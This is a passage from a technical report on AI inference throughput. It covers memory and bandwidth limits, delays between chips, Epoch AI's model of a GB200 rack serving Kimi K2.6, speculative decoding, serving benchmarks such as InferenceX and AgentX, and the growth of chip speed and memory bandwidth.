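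A minimum speed per user works the same way. If every user must get *u* tokens per second, a pass can last at most 1/*u* seconds, so it can read at most *M* / *u* bytes. Memory beyond that amount is useless for decoding, so a forecaster can use the smaller of *S* and *M* / *u* in the formula.

Erdil uses this comparison to argue that memory capacity rarely limits efficient serving on Nvidia chips. Reading all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory takes about 24 milliseconds, which gives each user 41 tokens per second. An operator that promises more speed than that reaches the bandwidth limit before it fills the memory. The threshold is 43 tokens per second for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and 28 for the later GB300, which has more memory and the same bandwidth. Real bandwidth is lower than specified, which makes capacity even less likely to be the limit. Speculative decoding makes it more likely,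 because each pass delivers several tokens.

Several papers from 2026 treat memory capacity as a separate limit. *TileLens* (2026) says that capacity limits the gains from batching because each added user adds another cache. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, propose a measure called the capacity footprint, which is the memory each request needs, including its share of the weights. They argue that the usual analysis, which considers only arithmetic and bandwidth, can't explain systems where utilisation of both is low.

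Their main example is long agent sessions, in which a coding agent's context can grow to 300,000 tokens and sometimes past a million. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, a 300,000-token cache would take 98 gigabytes, more than half the memory of a B200. Adding chips makes room for more such requests but doesn't increase the arithmetic done per byte.

A chip that rereads its whole memory on every pass uses all its bandwidth, so full memory alone would not leave both compute and bandwidth idle. Something else has to take up time or memory, such as delays between chips, a small batch on a mixture-of-experts model, which leaves most of the stored experts unread, or caches kept for agents that are waiting for a tool to finish. Zhao and Liu are most convincing about agents, whose caches can occupy memory without producing tokens.

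Yuan and Long apply the capacity argument to small operators. Their paper recommends the Skymizer HTX-301 accelerator, so its comparisons warrant some caution. They divide a chip's FLOP/s by its memory to show how much computing power a buyer must purchase with each gigabyte of memory. DeepSeek R1 needs about 400 gigabytes at 4-bit precision, so it would require about 1,700 of Groq's LPU chips, which hold only 0.23 gigabytes each.

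They also say that a node of eight GPUs can hold about 2,200 DeepSeek R1 caches of 32,000 tokens each. This looks about ten times too high for H100s. The weights leave 240 gigabytes free, and each cache needs about 1.1 gigabytes at 8 bits per value, so roughly 210 would fit. The correction strengthens their argument, because a node that holds fewer caches is even further from the batch size needed to use its arithmetic units fully.

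Under this formula, adding memory capacity without adding bandwidth can raise output by a factor of at most *S* / (*S* − *W*). That factor is 2.7 for DeepSeek R1 at 4 bits on eight H100s, where the weights fill most of the memory, but only 1.04 for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits on a GB200 rack. Memory capacity therefore constrains small systems much more than large racks, unless idle sessions fill the racks' memory.

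Ma and Patterson list memory capacity as a primary bottleneck for mixture-of-experts, reasoning and long-context models, though not for conventional decoding. They propose high-bandwidth flash as one remedy, since it would offer about ten times the capacity of HBM at similar bandwidth. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it could hold weights or slowly changing documents but not caches that grow with every token.

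### Delays between chips

The batching equation treats a group of chips as one large chip, so it leaves out the delays when chips exchange results. Erdil adds these delays to the time for each pass, which is otherwise the larger of the computing time and the memory-reading time. In the simple version of the model, *n* chips form a grid and each exchange runs along a row or column, so its delay grows with the square root of *n*. The memory-reading time is inversely proportional to *n*.

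For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, with four exchanges in each of 80 layers and one microsecond per hop between chips, a pass at or below the critical batch size takes:

pass time in milliseconds = 0.64 × (√*n* − 1) + 42.4 / *n*

Each user gets about 155 tokens per second with eight H100s and 234 with 26, but only about 160 with 100. Past 26 chips, the delay from adding more outweighs the gain from faster memory reads. In the same model, the highest possible speed is 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, using 11 chips, and 56 tokens per second for GPT-4, using 173 chips.

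At the best number of chips, the time per token grows roughly with the cube root of *W* / *M*, so doubling memory bandwidth shortens it by only about 20%. Erdil tests this against Groq's chips, which have 24 times the bandwidth of an H100 and so should be about 2.9 times as fast (the cube root of 24). The fastest Groq service was two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia one.

The time per token also grows with the number of layers. If larger models add layers in proportion to the fourth root of their size, that time grows with the square root of the parameter count. Google's best reported times for its PaLM models were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. These fit the rule well, since scaling up from the smallest model gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. Erdil warns that effects the calculation leaves out may be cancelling each other.

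These rules describe the speed one user can get and don't apply to total output. Doubling bandwidth doubles the cache bound *M* / *K* but speeds up a single user's text by only about a quarter.

The full model also counts the time to send data between chips, which grows with the batch. On a node of eight H100s, with 100 requests per chip and a model dimension of 10,000, this adds about 16 microseconds to each exchange. A bigger batch spreads the time spent reading weights over more requests, but it can't do the same for this added time, so fast services run below the critical batch size. For DeepSeek V3 at short contexts, with speculative decoding and customers who value speed highly, the best arrangement under the model is 54 H100s serving 247 requests at 116 tokens per second each. That is about 530 tokens per second per chip, or 2% of the 8-bit compute ceiling. This low output reflects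 a tradeoff between price and speed. A slower service can produce far more, as in the SGLang deployment, which generated about 2,800 output tokens per second per H100.

The results depend heavily on the assumed delay per exchange. Erdil uses a minimum of 6.8 microseconds, from Nvidia's fastest communication protocol. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a companion post, gives 30 microseconds for another protocol on the same type of machine. With 320 exchanges per pass, the first figure would limit Llama 3 70B to about 460 tokens per second for each user and the second to about 104, even if reading and arithmetic took no time. Ma and Patterson explain that decoding sends small messages often, so the delay before each message matters more than the network's bandwidth.

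Davies and colleagues reach similar conclusions for Llama 3 405B at 8 bits. They model chips with about 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth serving one user:

| Chips | Tokens per second, 4,000-token context | Tokens per second, 128,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86 | 80 |
| 32 | 290 | 271 |
| 128 | 776 | 743 |

Using sixteen times as many chips makes the system nine times as fast. On 128 chips, a pass takes 1.29 milliseconds, including 0.57 milliseconds for exchanges between chips. Doubling the memory bandwidth would shorten only the other 0.72 milliseconds, making the system about 39% faster. Davies and colleagues conclude that two to four times the bandwidth of today's HBM3 memory would help a great deal, but that further increases would bring diminishing returns unless the delays also fell.

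Context length barely matters in the table because a single user's cache is small beside 405 gigabytes of weights. With 32 users at 128,000 tokens, the memory needed rises from 409 to 1,385 gigabytes. Under the study's inputs, each user of the 128-chip system would then get about 310 tokens per second, for a total of about 10,000 tokens per second.

The abstract of *LIMINAL* reports a mean error of 7.6% against models running on existing hardware. The error was larger in a validation in the appendix, where the paper's model predicted 495 tokens per second for Llama 3 405B on an unnamed commercial chip, while a detailed simulation of that chip gave 283.

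### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch AI applied the batching equation to a current model, Kimi K2.6, and included the work of reading prompts. The model uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. It runs on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips with 13.4 terabytes of memory, 576 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 720 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at 4 bits. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The weights take 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, so Todd's two divisions would put the rack's output between about 1,150 tokens per second and about 11 million tokens per second.

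During prefill, each input token needs 64 billion FLOP for the weights. Attention adds 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers. With key and value sizes of 128, 64 heads, 61 layers and a context of 8,000 tokens, that is 16 billion FLOP per token. The rack does the attention arithmetic at 8 bits, which runs at half the speed of the weight arithmetic. For a request of 8,000 tokens, the weight arithmetic takes 0.71 milliseconds and attention takes 0.36, for a total of 1.07, which Epoch AI rounds to 1. Reading the weights from memory takes 0.87 milliseconds for the whole batch, and writing the cache takes 0.0005 milliseconds per request, so arithmetic is the limit at every batch size.

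During decoding, the model computes attention directly on its compressed cache. This saves bandwidth but takes about four times as much arithmetic, because each head works with 512 numbers per token instead of 128. Each output token needs 64 billion FLOP for the weights and 68 billion for attention. For 1,000 tokens, that comes to 0.28 milliseconds per request. Epoch AI gives 0.3 milliseconds and describes it as the time for each decoding step, but this figure must cover all 1,000 tokens.

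The average context during decoding is 8,500 tokens, the input plus half the output. Epoch AI uses this number, although its stated formula, half the sum of input and output, would give 4,500. The cache at 8,500 tokens is about 299 megabytes. Epoch AI's figure of 265 mebibytes, or 278 megabytes, is closer to the size at 8,000 tokens. Over 1,000 steps, reading a cache of either size takes about 0.5 milliseconds per request, and reading the weights takes another 868 milliseconds per batch. Bandwidth therefore limits decoding at every batch size.

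**Overlapping the two phases.** Prefill leaves bandwidth idle and decode leaves arithmetic units idle. In chunked prefill, the operator breaks new prompts into pieces and processes them in the same passes that generate text for earlier requests. The time for a full cycle is then the larger of total arithmetic and total data movement. Epoch AI gives these totals, in milliseconds:

arithmetic = 1.5 × *B*

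data = 869 + 0.5 × *B*

Memory reads and arithmetic take equal time at 869 users. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit and output stays at 667,000 tokens per second. These figures assume 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per request, 1 for prefill and 0.5 for decode, but the decode arithmetic was 0.3 a few steps earlier. The 0.5 may have been copied by mistake from the time for reading the cache, which is also 0.5. With the unrounded figures, arithmetic takes 1.34 milliseconds per request, the crossover moves to about 1,050 users, and the maximum output rises to 744,000 tokens per second.

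At 1,050 users, running the phases one after the other would give about 415,000 tokens per second, so overlapping them raises output by 80%. The overlap is less complete in practice because each request's attention needs its own cache and has to run separately from the shared pass. Epoch AI says this matters little at a context length of 8,000 tokens but matters more at longer ones.

This system has more than enough memory and speed per user. The rack has room for more than 40,000 such requests, and at the crossover each user would receive about 700 tokens per second, twenty times Epoch AI's minimum of 35. Delays are a bigger problem. An ideal pass takes 1.4 milliseconds, but Epoch AI later estimated a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token from a fit to benchmark runs. Adding only that delay would reduce the total for 1,050 users to about 164,000 tokens per second. Larger batches would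 recover most of the loss. With about 17,500 users, each getting 35 tokens per second, the rack would reach 82% of its ideal maximum.

### What speculative decoding adds

*EfficientRollout* describes the arithmetic capacity that decoding leaves idle as the budget for speculative decoding. If the main model accepts each draft token with probability *a* and the draft model proposes *k* at a time, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as:

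tokens per pass = (1 − *a*<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *a*)

Acceptance rates for draft tokens in the Llama family ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. At a rate of 0.8 with four draft tokens, a pass yields 2.95 tokens on average, which matches Epoch AI's threefold gain in decoding at a fixed batch size. Longer drafts bring diminishing gains because the average at that acceptance rate cannot exceed five tokens per pass.

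In the Kimi example, those settings cut the data moved during decoding to about a third. They also raise the arithmetic by about a third, because the model checks four tokens for every 2.95 it keeps. The crossover falls from 1,050 users to about 230. At 230 users, output triples from roughly 230,000 tokens per second to 690,000. Above 1,050 users, speculative decoding lowers the maximum output from 744,000 tokens per second to 693,000.

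Epoch AI estimates an overall gain of 1.6 to 2 times, because prefill gets no benefit. That range fits a rack that alternates between prefill and decode with roughly 300 to 900 users. If the phases overlap, the result could range from a slight loss to a threefold gain, depending on the batch.

Epoch AI's final theoretical figure for the rack is 610,000 tokens per second, but it starts from 640,000 when it later corrects for real inefficiencies. The simplified formulas leave out the part of attention that encodes each token's position. Including it in the recalculation above lowers the maximum from 693,000 to about 645,000, close to Epoch AI's second figure. The 5% difference between Epoch AI's two figures is small compared with the correction for inefficiencies, which lowers the estimate to 400,000.

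### Long contexts

The table repeats the calculation for longer prompts, using the same formulas and 1,000 output tokens, without speculative decoding. Times are in milliseconds per request. The last column assumes that the rack already holds the cache for the whole prompt from an earlier turn, so it needs no prefill.

| Input tokens | Prefill arithmetic | Decode arithmetic | Cache reading | Crossover (users) | Maximum output tokens per second | Maximum with prompt cached |
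|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.07 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 1,050 | 744,000 | 1.9 million |
| 25,000 | 5.7 | 0.66 | 1.6 | 180 | 158,000 | 640,000 |
| 128,000 | 102 | 2.9 | 7.8 | 9 | 9,500 | 128,000 |

Epoch AI gives a crossover of 130 users at 25,000 tokens, compared with 180 in the recalculation. Adding position encoding lowers the recalculated figure to about 150, and the separate handling of attention may explain the remaining difference.

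Prefill dominates at long contexts because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. The formula overstates this arithmetic by about a factor of two because it assumes that every input token attends to the full context, when each attends only to the tokens before it. Correcting this would raise the maximum at a context of 128,000 tokens from 9,500 to about 16,700 tokens per second.

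Cached prompts make a much larger difference. Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn with a new prompt, and says a fuller account would include multi-turn conversations. A coding agent typically resends a long history with a small addition each time. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of input tokens come from cache when it estimates how many tokens a software engineer's budget would buy. The same assumption would give the rack about 43,000 output tokens per second at 128,000 tokens, more than four times the figure for new prompts.

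Caching also changes which resource is scarce. In Epoch AI's model, arithmetic becomes the limit at fewer users as prompts lengthen, although Epoch AI describes long-context work as more deeply memory-bound. Arithmetic limits the processing of new prompts, but when the whole prompt is cached, reading the cache takes nearly three times as long as the arithmetic, and memory capacity starts to matter as well. Each 128,000-token request needs about 4.5 gigabytes, so the rack can hold about 2,900 requests and would generate about 123,000 tokens per second, or 43 per user.

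Speculative decoding can reverse this again. With 2.95 tokens per pass, reading the cache for 1,000 output tokens takes 2.7 milliseconds per request and the arithmetic takes 4.0, so arithmetic becomes the limit even during decoding. Erdil likewise finds that models with this kind of compressed cache often reach the arithmetic limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. For Llama and Mistral models, which store larger caches and do less arithmetic per byte, Erdil finds that bandwidth remains the limit at long contexts for any batch size.

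## What serving benchmarks show about real throughput

The batching equation and Epoch AI's rack model assume that chips run at their rated speeds. Testers measure the actual speed by loading an AI model onto the chips, sending requests and counting the tokens.

### How a serving benchmark works

The tester chooses a model, the precision of its weights, the chips and the serving software. A fixed number of simulated users then send requests. The tester records the tokens per second per chip and per user, then repeats the test with more users. The results form a curve because total output trades off against speed per user. One curve in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* falls from about 5,900 tokens per second per chip to about 200 as the speed per user rises from 25 tokens per second to 260.

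SemiAnalysis's *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* advises buyers to compare systems at the same speed per user, because the system with the highest peak throughput may have lower throughput than others at the speed a coding product needs.

These curves come from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, point out that chip performance jumps each year while serving software improves every day, so a benchmark has to rerun its tests continually. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that by August 2026 the full set of tests ran on more than 1,000 chips drawing about 2 megawatts.

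InferenceX began with independent requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the lengths Epoch AI used for its rack. These requests poorly represent coding agents, which now account for much of the traffic. vLLM cites an OpenAI report that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, generated 64% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output tokens for enterprise customers as of June 2026.

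### Replaying the work of coding agents

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added a workload called AgentX, built from recordings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes 393 sessions from users who agreed to the recording. SemiAnalysis removed the text and kept the timing, the token counts and a record of which 64-token blocks recur from one request to the next. The test program fills the blocks with invented code, so a server can reuse its KV cache as it would have in the original session.

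The median request has 142,016 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. Because agents resend their history at every turn, more than 96% of the input can come from cache, according to vLLM.

Each simulated agent waits for an answer, pauses for as long as the original tool took to run, and then sends its next request. Some sessions split into parallel subagents, so 50 agents can have more than 50 requests in progress. The test starts each session between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, fills the caches, and then measures for an hour. The test's invented text would change how often the main model accepts draft tokens in speculative decoding, so SemiAnalysis sets the acceptance rate to one measured on real coding prompts.

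*AA-AgentPerf*, from Artificial Analysis, uses shorter sessions. Three open models generated them by fixing issues in public code repositories, and most are kept private so that vendors can't tune their systems for them. The median output is about 150 tokens.

At the launch in June 2026, the tester found a system's capacity by doubling the number of agents until the system missed a target, then searching between the last two numbers for the limit. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, Artificial Analysis set these targets:

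| Output speed | Longest wait for the first token |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
| 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

A quarter of requests can run below the target speed, so the speed guarantee is looser than it sounds. One request in twenty can also exceed the waiting limit. The benchmark's current version publishes a curve instead of using the search, much as InferenceX does.

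### Current results

SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* ranks chips on AgentX for an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at a speed of 50 tokens per second per user. The newest run dates from 21 August 2026.

| Chip | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 (rack of 72) | 8,047 |
| Nvidia B300 | 6,083 |
| Nvidia GB200 (rack of 72) | 4,579 |
| Nvidia B200 | 3,976 |
| AMD MI355X | 1,622 |

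The same GB200 system peaks at 9,890 tokens per second per chip when users accept slower text, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*. That is more than double the system's figure in the table.

In September 2026, vLLM published higher AgentX results for three models. For each model, at least 90% of the traffic ran above 50 tokens per second per user. The totals count input, output and cached tokens. The last column below gives an upper limit on output, derived from vLLM's estimate of what the same traffic would cost at Claude Opus 5 prices.

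| Model | Chips | Agents | Total tokens per second per chip | Output tokens per second per chip, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 GB300s | 256 | 83,000 | 1,070 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 B300s | 24 | 70,000 | 750 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 GB300s | 48 | 11,800 | 140 |

The DeepSeek system handled about 3.6 billion tokens an hour, which would have cost $2,926 at Opus prices, an average of 82 cents per million tokens. Opus charges 50 cents per million for cached input and $25 per million for output. Even if every input token had come from cache, output could have made up no more than 1.3% of the tokens. The ratio of input to output in the median request suggests a lower share, about 0.3%.

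A total from AgentX therefore can't be used in place of a total from the older tests. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports about 11,200 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro in June 2026, at 50 tokens per second per user. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so only about 1,240 of the 11,200 are output tokens. The AgentX total is more than seven times as high, but its output rate is lower.

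The trade outlet Forkast gives a launch figure for AA-AgentPerf of 91,507 agents per megawatt for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a GB300 rack at 20 tokens per second. At that rate, a chip drawing one kilowatt would serve about 90 agents. In vLLM's AgentX run, each GB300 served 21 agents, but those agents got text nearly three times as fast and had contexts about five times as long as in AA-AgentPerf.

### Epoch AI's calibration

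Epoch AI used InferenceX to correct its model of a GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6. It compared the uncorrected model with 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 on various Nvidia chips and found that the model overestimated performance fivefold on average. K2.5 appears to share K2.6's architecture. The predictions came closest to the measurements when the model assumed 65% of peak FLOP/s, 30% of peak bandwidth and a fixed 5 milliseconds per decode step, so Epoch AI adopted those values.

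The runs can separate these effects because they cover different batch sizes and bottlenecks. The fit minimised the median error in the measured wait for the first token and the measured time per token after that. Using medians kept a few badly configured runs from distorting the result.

The 30% figure is lower than Epoch AI expected. The model leaves out the time chips spend sending data to one another, so the figure reflects that time as well as memory performance. Epoch AI also used one set of values for every chip and configuration, although the delay per step probably varies with both.

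Tests with a single user show that fixed delays can keep throughput far below what memory bandwidth allows. SemiAnalysis calculates that eight B200s have enough bandwidth to give one user of the model GLM-5 about 3,000 tokens per second at 4 bits, or about 1,500 at 8 bits. The best conventional result at 8 bits was 136 tokens per second, on short prompts. TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decode step into one continuous job on the chip, reached 494. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the shortfall to the time spent starting and synchronising thousands of small programs for each token, a delay that faster memory doesn't reduce.

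Fixed delays also explain why the correction is much smaller for a full rack than for the average test. Reading all of Kimi's weights once takes the rack 0.9 milliseconds at peak bandwidth, but 7.9 milliseconds with the fitted values. In a large batch, thousands of users share that delay. Repeating the calculation with the fitted values and speculative decoding gives about 11,000 users, each receiving Epoch AI's minimum of 35 tokens per second. Arithmetic then limits throughput, and the 65% accounts for nearly all the remaining loss. Epoch AI's estimate for the rack falls from 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000.

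That output rate is about 350 times the bandwidth floor and 3.6% of the compute ceiling. But the ceiling counts forward passes for input tokens as well as output tokens, and the rack processes eight input tokens for each output token. Counting both, it processes about 3.6 million tokens per second, roughly a third of the ceiling.

### Comparing the estimate with measured racks

InferenceX has also measured Kimi K2.5 on GB200s directly. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per chip in April 2026, for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. That figure must include input tokens, because in the article's B200 tests, 64 users received 29 tokens per second each, or about 1,900 in total, while the reported throughput was 4,021 for each chip.

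At 36 tokens per second per user, close to Epoch AI's minimum, the GB200 result was almost the same as the peak. If a whole rack did as well per chip, the result would compare with the estimates as follows:

| One GB200 rack, Kimi K2.5 or K2.6 | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth floor | 1,150 | – | 0.01% |
| Measured in April 2026, scaled to 72 chips | 101,000 | 905,000 | 8% |
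| Epoch AI, fitted | 400,000 | 3.6 million | 32% |
| Epoch AI, before fitting | 640,000 | 5.8 million | 51% |
| Compute ceiling | – | 11.3 million | 100% |

Even before the fit, Epoch AI's estimate is half the ceiling, because attention and rejected draft tokens use the rest of the arithmetic. The measured rack's throughput is a quarter of the fitted estimate.

Part of the gap may come from speculative decoding, which the April tests did not use and which Epoch AI expects to raise throughput by 1.6 to 2 times. System size probably matters too. Epoch AI says the largest Kimi experiments were much smaller than a full rack, so its figure extends the fit to batches that nobody had tested. The fit also matched response times rather than throughput per chip, and a model can predict response times better than throughput.

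Later tests narrowed the gap only a little. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72*, which uses prices from July 2026, reports 8,980 tokens per second per chip on GB200s at 64 tokens per second per user, about twice the April curve's value at that speed. For a rack, this comes to 72,000 output tokens per second, whereas Epoch AI's fitted values would give about 370,000. For this model and prompt length, public software has reached around 100,000 output tokens per second per rack, and 400,000 is better treated as an estimate of what a very well-tuned full rack might reach.

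Number format can change throughput by as much as speculative decoding. On B200s, Kimi peaked at about 3,900 tokens per second per chip with weights in Nvidia's NVFP4 format and at 1,800 with ordinary 4-bit integers, according to SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*. Both formats use four bits, but the B200 has fast arithmetic units only for NVFP4. Epoch AI's settings pair integer weights with the chip's NVFP4 speed, which tends to push the estimate up.

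### How much software alone has added

InferenceX reruns its tests as software changes, so it can show gains on the same chips. The first three rows below track DeepSeek V4 Pro from its release in late April 2026.

| Model and chip | Period in 2026 | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, B200 | Late April to 5 June | 300,000 per MW | Nearly 500,000 per MW | 1.7× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 | April to June | 2,200 per chip | 11,200 per chip | 5× |
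| DeepSeek V4 Pro, MI355X | 26 days from late April | 20 per chip | 2,256 per chip | 110× |
| Qwen3.5 397B, MI355X | February to May | 1,300 per chip | 6,400 per chip | 5× |

All figures are in tokens per second. The first row comes from *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), which holds the speed at 50 tokens per second per user and counts all the power the data centre has to supply. The second row comes from PyTorch, also at about 50 tokens per second per user. The two AMD rows come from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*.

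The 110-fold gain reflects the poor starting point more than the chip. On release day, AMD's software could run the model only at 8 bits and gave each user one or two tokens per second, which made it unusable. Shan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to AMD engineers replacing slow fallback code and then getting the expert weights to work at 4 bits. The GB300 gain also had several causes. The later test used speculative decoding and the earlier one did not. According to Shan and colleagues, engineers also spread the experts over 16 chips instead of eight and gave prefill many more chips.

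The B200 row is the best guide to what operators can expect from a chip whose software already works well. Applying the larger gains to all chips would assume that every system starts out badly configured.

Operators can still gain a great deal from tuning. Nvidia ran Kimi K2.5 on 24 GB200s, using agent sessions of about 200,000 tokens, and added four features one after another: routing requests to the chips that hold their caches, speculative decoding, using separate chips for prefill and decode, and storing caches outside the chips' memory. Its *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* reports that throughput per chip roughly tripled and each user received text faster.

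vLLM found a large gain in a single setting. By default, one long new prompt could take up every pass while short requests waited behind it. Limiting each prompt to 512 tokens per pass raised total throughput for DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s by up to 93%, at the cost of a longer wait for whoever sent the long prompt. In another case, moving caches into ordinary server memory raised vLLM's output by 82%, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact*. Gains of this kind come from reusing caches and scheduling work better, and they would not show up in a forecast based only on chip speed and bandwidth.

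### Limits of the benchmarks

Every model in these tests has public weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google serve most of their traffic from models with secret sizes and architectures, on software that outsiders can't test. Epoch AI guesses from API prices that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. Greater size would lower its throughput on the same rack, while better private software would raise it. Quilici and colleagues say that capacity planners at several leading laboratories use InferenceX data, but this doesn't show what rates those laboratories achieve.

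The tests also measure chips under steady load. Artificial Analysis counts only periods when every agent has been active for at least 30 seconds. Real traffic rises and falls over the day, so a forecaster has to allow for idle hours. Anthropic has tried to even out its traffic by lowering quotas at busy times and rewarding customers for using the service at other times.

Breakdowns reduce output further, and a one-hour test is unlikely to capture them. SemiAnalysis' own GB300 cluster was out of service when DeepSeek V4 came out, so it borrowed two racks from the cloud company CoreWeave. Software can also keep running while producing errors. For more than a week after the release, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM corrupted DeepSeek V4 Pro's calculations under default settings, and a test that measured only token counts would have included the incorrect output in throughput. InferenceX checks accuracy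 at every point on its curves to catch such errors.

Benchmark comparisons between chips partly reflect who tuned the configurations. In the first AA-AgentPerf results, Nvidia submitted the configurations for its B300 and GB300, and Artificial Analysis ran and verified them. Artificial Analysis built the configurations for Nvidia's older H200 and AMD's MI355X itself, and cautioned that these might have more room to improve. Nvidia advertises up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on the GB300 as on the H200 at the 180-token target, but some of that difference may come from Nvidia's tuning rather than the chips.

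Both companies helped with AgentX, and its results also depend on the software. The MI355X reached only a fifth of the GB300's throughput on Kimi K3 with vLLM. With ATOM, AMD's own serving program, it beat the GB300 on performance per dollar for requests that take 40 to 60 seconds, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. Shan and colleagues had written in June that ATOM had no production customers, so few operators were getting that performance at the time.

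Ratios between generations also depend on the speed target. Nvidia measured its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on AgentX at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. Older chips do badly at such speeds. On Kimi with 8,000-token prompts, a GB300's throughput falls from 9,986 tokens per second when each user gets 64 tokens per second to 771 when each gets 141. The 30-fold ratio would therefore greatly overstate the gain for a service that promises each user only 50 tokens per second.

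## Growth in chip computing speed, memory bandwidth and total supply

The benchmarks describe chips that operators already have. A forecast for a later year also needs the speed and bandwidth of future chips, and how many of them makers will ship.

### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2020

The table below gives speeds in trillions of operations per second. The dense columns apply to ordinary models. The sparse column gives the speed Nvidia advertises at the lowest precision shown, which applies only when many weights are zero. At 16 bits, the chips up to the GB300 run at half their 8-bit speed.

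| Chip and first year of sales | Dense, 8 bits | Dense, 4 bits | Sparse | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | FLOP per byte, 8 bits | FLOP per byte, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 | – | 1,248 | 2.0 | 80 | 312 | – |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 | – | 3,958 | 3.35 | 80 | 591 | – |
| H200 (2024) | 1,979 | – | 3,958 | 4.8 | 141 | 412 | – |
| GB200 (2024) | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 8.0 | 186 | 625 | 1,250 |
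| GB300 (2025) | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 8.0 | 288 | 625 | 1,875 |
| Rubin (2026) | 17,500 | 35,000 | 50,000 | 22 | 288 | 795 | 1,591 |

The A100's 8-bit figure is for whole numbers, because the chip has no 8-bit fractional arithmetic. The 4-bit speeds and memory figures for the GB200 and GB300 are one chip's share of the rack totals that Epoch AI uses. Nvidia also sells the same processors in eight-chip servers as the B200 and B300. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists their 4-bit speeds as 9,000 and 13,500, which are 10% lower than those of the GB200 and GB300.

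Advertised speeds would mislead a forecaster here. The sparse figure is the same for the GB200 and the GB300, although the dense 4-bit speed rose by half. For Rubin, Nvidia quotes its inference figure of 50,000 but lists 35,000 for training, which the table uses as the dense speed. Rubin's memory figures come from Nvidia's January 2026 announcement.

Other makers' chips have similar memory. Google's TPU 8i, designed for inference, has 288 gigabytes of memory and 8.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to Huxiu's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a Chinese trade article.

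### The memory wall

The memory wall is the tendency of arithmetic speed to grow faster than memory bandwidth, so that arithmetic units spend more time waiting for data. An earlier Epoch study of 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023, which ALLPCB reposted, estimated that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. This is growth of 35% and 18% a year, so the number of operations a chip can perform for each byte it moves to or from memory doubles about every five years.

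Computing speed and memory bandwidth have both grown much faster since then. From the A100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed rose 28-fold and bandwidth 11-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 1.3 and 1.8 years respectively. The ratio of the two rose from 312 to 795 operations per byte, doubling every four to five years. This ratio has therefore kept growing at roughly its old pace, even though memory bandwidth improved more than twice as fast as in the older trend.

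Operations per byte nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100, fell with the H200, then rose with the GB200 to only 6% above the H100's level. Rubin raises the 8-bit ratio by 27% over the GB300 but lowers the dense 4-bit ratio by 15%, so whether the ratio rises or falls with the newest chip depends on the precision an operator uses.

Memory bandwidth is hard to increase because there is limited space for memory at the processor's edge. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that each HBM stack needs more than a thousand wires to the processor and must sit directly against its edge. Memory can use only two of the four edges, because the other two carry connections to the rest of the system. Makers have still increased bandwidth by using faster signalling and fitting more stacks in each package. They also add more layers to each stack, which increases capacity but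 not bandwidth.

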